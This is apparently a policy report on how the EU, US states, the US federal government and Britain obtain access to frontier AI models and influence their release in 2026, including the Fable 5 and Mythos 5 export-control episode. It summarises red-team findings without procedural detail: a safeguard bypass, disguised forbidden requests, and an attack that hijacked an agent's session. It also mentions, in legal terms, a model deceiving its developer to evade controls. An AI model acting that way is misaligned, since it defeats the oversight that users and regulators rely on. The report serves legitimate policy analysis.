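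If the lawyers are right, the EU has much weaker rights to access a model before release than Article 92 suggests. It could demand the weights of a model that Europeans already use, but it could not demand access to the developer's next and more dangerous model until that model was released. The emergency power to keep a model off the market would still be useful, but officials would have to decide whether to use it based on documents and older models.

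### Mythos: access by negotiation

The EU secured an offer of access to Anthropic's Mythos without compulsory powers. Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026 and limited it to selected institutions because it was so good at finding security flaws. The EU asked for access, and in late May Anthropic offered it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The Commission's statement welcomed only "potential future access" to Mythos, though news reports in June treated the matter as settled. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* said that the company was "finally giving in". Anthropic had told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share the model. The two sides then argued for months over what kind of access ENISA would get, and US restrictions on foreign access complicated the talks. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, more than three months after the offer,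 according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA did not get access to the newer Mythos 5.1.

The EU secured access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber model sooner, in May, according to Mint. So a government without compulsory powers can get access from a willing company, but the timing and the version depend on the company and its home government.

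Virkkunen had said that access would become mandatory in August where necessary. The final agreement came five weeks after that date, and the prospect of mandatory access may have encouraged Anthropic to settle. But there is no sign that the Commission used Article 92, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement". Even under Article 92, Anthropic could have refused to delay access while awaiting permission only if US law let it comply. A company under a US export restriction might have to choose between a European fine and breaking American law, and would probably choose the fine.

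The EU could respond by keeping the model out of Europe. That threat works well against a product with millions of European customers, but less well against one like Mythos, which Anthropic was already withholding from nearly everyone.

### What American states can demand

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must:

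- publish a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, with a summary of their risk assessments
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury
- send the same office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule

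The last duty gives California information that a review shortly before release could easily miss. But the company writes the summary, and the state has no right to run the model to check it.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. A developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might fall into that category or might not have to be reported at all.

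New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and imposes similar duties, but gives companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. Illinois's SB 315 also requires annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor can examine things that a company would leave out of its own summary. Because the law requires the audits, a company can't stop them as it could under the voluntary White House Accord. The audits don't give state officials direct access to a model, though.

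California and New York both came close to regulating releases directly. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature included a similar ban in the RAISE Act in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a final version without it. The reporting duties survived, presumably because they burden companies much less.

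The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. $1 million is less than one-millionth of OpenAI's November valuation. Embarrassment may be the stronger deterrent, since anyone can compare a company's published framework with what it did. State attorneys general can also investigate under older consumer-protection laws, and Virkkunen said in Lisbon that several American states were already looking into the agent incidents.

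### Federal demands for information

The federal government could briefly require developers to share information about frontier models. In October 2023 President Joe Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Under his order, the Commerce Department had to make developers report their plans to train models with more than 10^26 operations, who held the models' weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests.

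Biden's order applied earlier in a model's development than EO 14409 does, because a company had to tell the government about a large training run before it began. But the order only required reporting and didn't let officials run the model or stop the training. The Commerce Department began collecting information, and in September 2024 its export-control bureau proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau had finished the rule. A later president could try to impose the same requirement while the Defense Production Act remains in force.

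The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, can already demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony when it investigates unfair or deceptive practices, and can ask a court to enforce the demand. It can also order companies to file special reports without accusing them of anything, as it did in 2024 when it studied investments in AI developers. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the AI industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

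These powers would help the FTC find out whether a company misled customers about its safeguards. They are less suited to deciding whether a new model is safe to release, because the agency would have to tie the danger to a consumer-protection or competition violation, and its investigations often take more than a year. Investigations can still have severe consequences. In a 2021 settlement, the photo-app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial-recognition models it had built with users' photos without proper consent.

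### A federal bill to require testing

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part. They would have to hand over code, weights and training data on request. Developers couldn't release a model without complying, and violations would carry fines of at least $1 million a day.

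The bill seems to require developers to take part in the programme before they can release a model, but it contains no stated requirement that the model pass. A developer that cooperated fully and got an alarming result might therefore still be free to release the model. The bill also requires the department to develop options for controlling superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", so its sponsors treat public ownership as an option the government might consider after testing the models.

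Congress hasn't passed the bill, and it will lapse when the current session ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors could reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarizes. Their win may make some form of compulsory testing more likely, but Trump could veto a bill that requires it.

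### The price of an approval

A government can also obtain rights when a company needs its permission for something else. OpenAI was in this position in 2025, when it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shareholders. State attorneys general supervise charities to make sure their assets serve their stated purpose. The non-profit that controls OpenAI was a Delaware corporation based in California, so the attorney general of either state could have sued to block the plan.

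Neither did, but both set conditions. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published hers in a statement of no objection in October 2025, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. Among the main terms:

- On safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must leave aside shareholders' financial interests.
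- The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the company's rules would otherwise allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the non-profit's board but not on the board of the business. The chair can attend the business's board meetings as an observer and see the safety information that its directors receive.
- Jennings gets advance notice of significant changes to the company's governance.

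The first of these excludes shareholders' interests, which a public benefit corporation's directors normally have to balance against other interests. Under this rule, which the attorneys general obtained without buying shares, OpenAI's directors can't cite the cost to shareholders as a reason to release a model they consider unsafe.

The committee's power over releases was less of a concession, because OpenAI had already announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a launch over safety concerns. The conditions made that power harder to remove, since OpenAI can no longer quietly abolish the committee or fill it with directors of the business. If it tried, the attorneys general could go back to court.

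The states themselves gained little access. The terms listed above give them no right to test a model or receive the committee's findings, and they cannot order the committee to halt a release. The arrangement depends on whether the committee's members are willing to oppose the company. The board of OpenAI's non-profit picks those members, and most of that board also sat on the board of the business when the restructuring took effect.

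This kind of bargaining also works only when a company needs something from the government. The attorneys general had great leverage over OpenAI because it had begun as a charity and needed their approval to restructure. They couldn't have asked the same of Anthropic, which has always been a for-profit company. After approving OpenAI's restructuring, the states could enforce the terms but had much less power to demand new ones.

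### The 30-day case in Brussels

Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which plans to release a possibly dangerous model in 30 days, sells its older models in Europe. It has signed the EU's code of practice, a set of commitments that companies can use to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories commit to submitting a safety report on a new model by the time they release it, so the AI Office might learn nothing useful until day 30.

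Mätzler notes that the office has a whistleblower tool. If an employee used it on the first day, the office could consult the AI Board and demand access within the week. The procedural rules do not guarantee the company a minimum amount of time to comply. If the developer cooperated and the Commission moved very quickly, testers might have the model by day 10 and nearly three weeks to examine it.

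But the developer could refuse, arguing that the act doesn't cover a model in testing. The Commission would then have to threaten a fine. It could impose one within the month only if it moved extremely quickly, because it must give a company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, which leaves nine days for everything else. It moved much more slowly in 2026. It sent its first questions in August and received the latest replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

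An emergency order is the only realistic way to stop the release. The Commission could use one to keep the model off the European market on day 30, but only if it had evidence that the developer had broken the act, for example by doing a poor risk assessment.

The developer could still release the model in America, and a criminal outside Europe could then use it to break into a European hospital's computer network. The ban would protect Europe from such attacks only if the developer decided the model wasn't worth releasing without European customers, or changed it everywhere to satisfy the Commission. For many other dangers, a European ban would be useful even if the model were released in America.

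### The 30-day case in California

California would probably learn about the model from the developer's public report on the day of release. The developer might mention the model earlier in a summary of risks from internal use, if it was already using the model and a summary was due that month. The developer's own test results wouldn't count as a critical safety incident, because nobody has been hurt and the model hasn't deceived anyone.

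Even if officials heard about the model in time, SB 53 would not give them the right to test it or the power to delay it. They could read the company's published framework and ask whether the planned safeguards met it. If the developer had promised stronger protections for a model with this ability, it would have a reason to delay, because releasing the model without them would break the law. If it did so anyway, the attorney general could sue for up to $1 million, but customers would already have the model.

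## Has government review changed what AI labs release?

No American law lets federal officials demand a new model for testing, but in June 2026 they used export-control law to take two of Anthropic's models off the market three days after launch. Anthropic brought them back less than three weeks later with stricter safeguards. In the same month, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers and, at the government's request, waited another 13 days to release it to the public. These are the clearest cases so far of a government changing the release of a frontier model, and the US government held no shares in either company.

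### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from launch to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that would use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic's own posts and Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, give the main events:

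- 9 June: Anthropic released both models.
- 11 June: Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards.
- 12 June: Officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm, and by 10 pm Anthropic had switched off both models worldwide.
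- 26 June: Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations.
- 30 June: Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.
- 1 July: Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the public again.

In his first letter, Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report.

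The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the order took effect immediately, so the company switched the models off for everyone. A US official told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick back that night after realising that the models would have to go offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

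### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of sensitive civilian technology. Companies can usually look up whether their products need a licence, but officials can also tell a single company privately that it needs one, through an "is-informed" letter. The rules also cover "deemed exports". As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, a company that gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States may count as having exported it to that person's home country.

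Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Anthropic needed a licence to serve any foreign person in the world, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

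It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model stays on computers the company controls. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress has been considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests the department doesn't already have that power.

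The department's best answer is probably that access can leak the technology, because a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay replies that the rules exclude finished software from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The order was still effective for the few weeks it was in force. Anthropic obeyed within five hours, because a company that defied the order and then lost in court could face criminal penalties.

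### Who found the weakness

Amazon's researchers found the problem by testing Fable after its release, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Jassy then mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Bessent. The government may have played a more active role than this suggests. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Politico quoted an unnamed source who said officials had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

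Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion invested. But its researchers were testing a model already available to the public, and the published accounts don't mention Amazon using any shareholder rights to find the weakness or get it fixed.

Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those hours the government contributed.

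Early access didn't prevent the crisis. The government's testers may have missed the weakness, or they may have seen something similar and considered it minor. It's also possible that some officials objected before the launch and Anthropic went ahead. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

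The security agencies were worried partly about Mythos's customers. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for an earlier version of Mythos. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China.

Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said CAISI does that kind of assessment. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. But Lutnick's letter arrived about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, so any tests that the call prompted had to be done in about a day to inform the order. That might be enough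 time to confirm that the bypass worked, but probably not to measure how much it would help a hacker who already had other tools.

### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

White House adviser David Sacks said officials asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to fix anything. The source says officials gave no details in their first call and asked Anthropic to take Fable down within 90 minutes, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

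NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* cites Politico's account that officials spent around 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic. That is hard to reconcile with the account in which they first contacted the company on Friday, the day the letter arrived. Perhaps they spent much of the 24 hours talking among themselves. Both sides agree that a request came before the order and that the model was still available when the order arrived.

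Anthropic and officials also disagree about the danger. Anthropic says the bypass exposed only routine defensive work. In one case Fable showed how someone could exploit a software flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Cybersecurity experts wrote an open letter saying that other leading models had the same weakness. Officials told Fox Business that the bypass gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities.

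Anthropic's case looks stronger on the published evidence, since the company named the models it compared and outside experts made a similar point. But Anthropic chose and ran those tests itself, and officials may have had classified evidence. Officials could also reasonably have worried that a bypass with minor results in its first few days would produce worse ones later.

### The company's objections and the government's defence

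Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow weakness like this one, no developer could release anything new, because nobody knows how to make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to do so through a transparent process set out in law. It complained that it had received only verbal evidence and a letter without specifics.

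An administration official answered part of this by saying that the government wasn't applying the standard to everyone. Nolan reports that the official told Axios other models on the market were less capable than Mythos, and that any later model that reached its level would have to go through the government before release. Officials gave another reason in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems, which might take a few weeks. That goal would have required a delay even if Anthropic had fixed the bypass on the first day.

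Kessler also defended the process. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but he said that is-informed letters don't require their formal approval. That may be right about such letters in general, but Lutnick had also relied on the provision for emerging technologies. Kessler didn't address whether Lutnick had followed the interagency and public-notice process in that part of the law. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already asked about this in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office.

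The R Street Institute called the order the "mandatory preclearance regime" that EO 14409 had ruled out ten days earlier. Lutnick's words when he withdrew the controls support that description. He wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

### What Anthropic changed

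Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's answers. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Anthropic passes those requests to an older model.

A US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency rejected Anthropic's first changes to its safeguards as not good enough, and that the company then made more. If that account is right, it is the best evidence from the episode that government testing shaped a product, because Anthropic released different safeguards from the ones it first offered.

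It is less clear that the new safeguards made the public much safer. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that about the old safeguards, the government had shut down a model that its own testers considered well protected. CAISI may have considered the old safeguards strong apart from one gap, or the National Security Agency may have been harder to satisfy.

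The order also changed who could use Mythos. The letter of 26 June cleared it for over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Four days later he withdrew the licence requirement altogether, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government before giving Mythos to its other partners at home and abroad. Officials therefore kept some say over who could use Mythos after giving up the legal power they had used in June.

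Anthropic also promised the government more access in future:

- "expanded early access" to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release
- Anthropic staff to work alongside the government's testers
- prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and a chance to test the new safeguards that Anthropic builds in response
- computing power for government testing and research

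The company didn't specify how many days testers would get, and it didn't promise to hold back a model if they objected.

In this case, a private company first provided information. The model was taken down only after a request failed and a legal order followed. Testing then helped officials decide when the model could return. Without testers, officials could still have forced Fable offline, but they would have had to take Anthropic's word that it had fixed the problem or keep the model offline for longer.

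### GPT-5.6: a request two weeks later

OpenAI showed officials what GPT-5.6 could do before launching it. On 25 June, Washenko (2026) reported in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers* that the public would have to wait. The preview began the next day with a small group of partners whose names OpenAI had shared with the government. A Bloomberg report cited by The Stack put their number at 20. Lutnick cleared Mythos for more than 100 organisations that day, so OpenAI, which had cooperated, started with fewer customers than Mythos's developer, which was under an export order.

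OpenAI said that it held the preview at the government's request and that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". It objected that the process kept the best tools from businesses, developers, foreign partners and the people who defend computer networks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". His complaint suggests that officials had some say in choosing the partners, although OpenAI's announcement could be read as meaning that it had only told officials who the partners were.

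OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. The government's request had changed when the model came out and which customers got it first. Axios reported in early July that OpenAI was holding daily technical discussions with officials about the release, so testing may also have changed the model's safeguards, but no specific change is publicly known.

The delay was legally voluntary, because OpenAI had received no order. But when OpenAI agreed to it, Fable was still offline, and an official had already said publicly that future models at Mythos's level would have to go through the government. Kessler was more explicit in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't use the voluntary process.

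OpenAI's own explanation also suggests that it felt pressure. It called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability" in the coming weeks, but releasing the model to everyone on 26 June would have been a much stronger path if OpenAI had felt free to do so.

OpenAI might still have chosen a staged release. Anthropic had limited the first version of Mythos in April without being ordered to. OpenAI also had other reasons to stay friendly with the administration, including the talks about a government shareholding. The government's request probably changed OpenAI's plan, and the order to Anthropic probably made refusing look dangerous. Outsiders can't know whether OpenAI would have agreed to the same 13 days if Fable had never gone offline.

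### Flaws that companies fixed without an order

Some effects of government testing get much less attention. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a post about flaws that CAISI and UK AISI had reported to them.

CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. By combining them with a trick that misled the AI, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the agent's session and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report. Early access to the product helped CAISI's testers understand how it worked, but they attacked the version OpenAI had already released, so their testing made the product safer without changing its release.

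UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by changing its software, its enforcement of its usage policies and the classifiers that screen conversations.

Anthropic let both institutes test several versions of the safeguards for its Claude models. The testers found ways to disguise forbidden requests so that the safeguards didn't detect them. One method worked so broadly that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking it.

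Neither company described any government pressure to make these changes, and learning about the flaws was probably enough to prompt them. The companies wanted to fix the flaws anyway, and doing so cost far less than taking a product off the market. Without the government's testers, some of the flaws might have remained until a private researcher or a criminal found them.

These accounts come from the companies, though, and a developer has little reason to publicize a government warning it ignored. We therefore can't infer from these fixes how often testers' advice leads to changes.

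### Later releases

Later releases provide little evidence of whether government review changes what labs release. When Altman called the review of GPT-6 Astra "productive", he could have meant that testers found a dangerous flaw and OpenAI fixed it, or that the review ended on time and nothing changed. Review results can stay secret, so the lack of reported changes to Astra or to Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber isn't good evidence that there were none.

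A public delay like the one for GPT-5.6 is easier to notice than a new safeguard, but before attributing the delay to government review, outsiders would still need to rule out the developer's own tests as the cause.

### Did access come from the power to coerce?

Perhaps developers give the government access only because it could hurt them if they didn't. In that case, the government's influence would come from its coercive power, and access would be one result of that power. The events of June partly support this. Anthropic promised "expanded early access" in the same post in which it announced the end of the export controls. In the letter that partly cleared Mythos, Lutnick also noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

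Anthropic was already giving the government access under its August 2024 testing agreement. It also says it had been working with officials on the approach behind EO 14409 since about late April 2026. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that, in the weeks before the order, Anthropic cut off a telecoms company's access to Mythos soon after the government asked. The request therefore changed who could use the model before the government imposed any export controls on it.

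Those earlier examples don't show that companies would cooperate with a powerless government either, because developers have probably always given some thought to what American officials could do to them. In August 2024, Biden's order under the Defense Production Act was still in force, and California's legislature was about to pass a bill that would have restricted releases. By spring 2026, Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon.

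Access doesn't appear to have led to the order to Anthropic, which was prompted by a report from Amazon. It better explains the request to limit GPT-5.6's release, which officials made after seeing what the model could do. The government's coercive power seems to have widened the access it already had and made its requests harder to refuse. That power could also make access worse. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might discourage labs from being open with the government about future models.

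Two contested releases are too few to settle whether government review changes what AI labs release. Both involved the same administration, in the same month, and models whose hacking abilities worried officials. They also weren't independent, because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic. A better test would be a case where a developer refused a similar request from a government with no legal power to punish it, but neither release fits that description.

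The two cases show that a government can change a release without owning any of the company, but not what a shareholding would have added. A government that owned 5% of Anthropic might have acted the same way, or it might have hesitated to shut down the company's newest product weeks after the company filed to go public.

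## Who can end government access, and how easily?

Most of the access the US government had in 2026 could end within a day. A developer can stop sending models to CAISI, and a president can revoke EO 14409 with a signature. Shares last longer because the company can't simply take them back, although a government can own them for years without using them.

| Right | Who can end it | What it takes |
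|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing agreement | the developer or the agency | declining to send, or to test, the next model |
| Framework under an executive order | the president | a new order |
| An agency's testing work | its department or the White House | moving the staff, cutting the budget or leaving the top job empty |
| Statutory right | the legislature, or a court that strikes the law down | a repeal or a judgment; Congress can also override a state's law |
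| Ordinary shares | the government that owns them | a sale, which can take years if the stake is large |
| Golden share | the government, a court, or an expiry date in its terms | a waiver, a judgment or the passing of time |

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, EO 14110, on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. He did so through EO 14148, which cancelled many of Biden's orders at once. Developers no longer had to report their large training runs, but the voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued, apparently because they didn't rest on the order and both companies were willing to go on.

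If a later president revoked EO 14409, CAISI's agreements could survive in the same way. Officials could also let the EO 14409 framework weaken through neglect, without revoking anything. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on money Congress has already approved for other work, so each agency has to pay for the reviews' staff and computers from its existing budget.

State laws are harder to remove, but Congress could end California's right to developers' reports by passing a law that overrides SB 53. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting a federal AI safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only less strict state laws. California's reporting rules might survive that version, depending on how courts compared them with the federal law.

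### Britain loses a model

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partner countries. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

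The US official also said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with British testers having attacked Fable 5's safeguards before its June launch and tested GPT-6 Astra before its September launch. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or the US government had finished with those models early enough to give the British access before launch.

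The one known loss of access involves Mythos 5.1. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that his institute hadn't had access to it. Anthropic said that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, which doesn't explain why access was restricted. The company may have been following the White House's request, or it may have chosen a small American launch itself. The EU's cybersecurity agency didn't get Mythos 5.1 either.

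Missing this one model mattered because Mythos is the line of models whose hacking abilities had worried governments most. Without access, the institute couldn't tell British banks and hospitals what to prepare for, and Anthropic lost the help of a team that had previously found serious flaws in its safeguards. British officials played the matter down, but the news came out in the same week that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was at the United Nations promoting the institute as a leader in AI safety.

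On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. When the Straits Times carried the news in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), neither the White House nor the companies had commented. The administration did not publicly explain why it made the request or why it dropped it, so it could presumably make the same request again at any time.

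Britain had no way to appeal. Its memoranda with the two companies aren't binding, and even binding contracts would have helped only if American law allowed the companies to honor them. As far as anyone has reported, the White House had only made a request, but both companies knew that the administration could turn it into an order. The June export order had barred Anthropic from giving its newest models to any foreign national, which would include British civil servants.

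A rule that American testers go first can leave British testers no time with a model before its release. If a developer finishes a model 30 days before release and US agencies keep it for all 30, British testers get it on the same day as everyone else, too late to warn the developer before customers have it. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing, and their institutes shared time before release when they ran joint tests later that year. A US promise that British testers could start within, say, ten days would protect British access better than another agreement with a developer.

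A British law requiring access would conflict with American export controls, as the EU's powers do, and OpenAI and Anthropic depend far more on the United States than on Britain.

### A testing centre with three names

CAISI shows how much an administration can change an agency without closing it. The Biden administration set up the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. When the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of regulation imposed "under the guise of national security". But Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* found that the centre's main work, testing models for dangers in hacking, biology and chemistry, had stayed largely the same. The second renaming, in 2026, probably didn't change the testing either.

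Staff changes did more damage. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, became the centre's director. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job, but the administration removed him after four days. According to a *Washington Post* report that Tom's Hardware cites, White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon.

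A former employee who tests a company's models has a conflict of interest, and the administration was entitled to worry about it. But Burns had already given up his financial interest, and nearly everyone who knows how to test these models has worked at or with a lab. Other candidates may now hesitate to give up a fortune in shares for a job that could end within a week.

His successor, Chris Fall, announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May and had resigned by 20 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The agreements remained in place after he left, but a gap in leadership usually hampers work that needs someone senior, such as pressing a reluctant developer for an earlier version of a model or defending an unwelcome finding to the commerce secretary.

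The White House has also become more involved in the centre. Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, who runs the science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to work under the two men, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. Cairncross's office also reportedly asked the labs to keep models from Britain.

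ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that critics fear political officials will soften or bury the centre's findings, while others think that being close to Trump could bring it more prominence and money. Both could be right. A White House official can reach a chief executive faster than a NIST scientist can. But developers agreed to share models with a technical agency. If they expect their test results to go straight to the people who negotiate with them over contracts and export controls, they may send fewer models or send them later.

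No law requires the centre to exist. On 25 June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would lapse in early January 2027 unless the full House and Senate passed it by then.

A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish, but officials could still neglect it almost as easily. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by statute in 2010, but in February 2025 the bureau's acting director told its staff to stop work. The employees' union could sue because the law lists duties the bureau must carry out. For the same reason, a law that required CAISI to test certain models and report to Congress every year would protect it better than a law that only established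 it. Developers could still refuse to take part unless the law also required them to.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. They later fell out over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, not over testing it. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes".

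On 3 March 2026, after the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This let the Pentagon keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Because he used two different laws, Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently.

In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic and permanently blocked that designation. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system, and the judge found that Hegseth had also punished the company for speaking publicly about AI.

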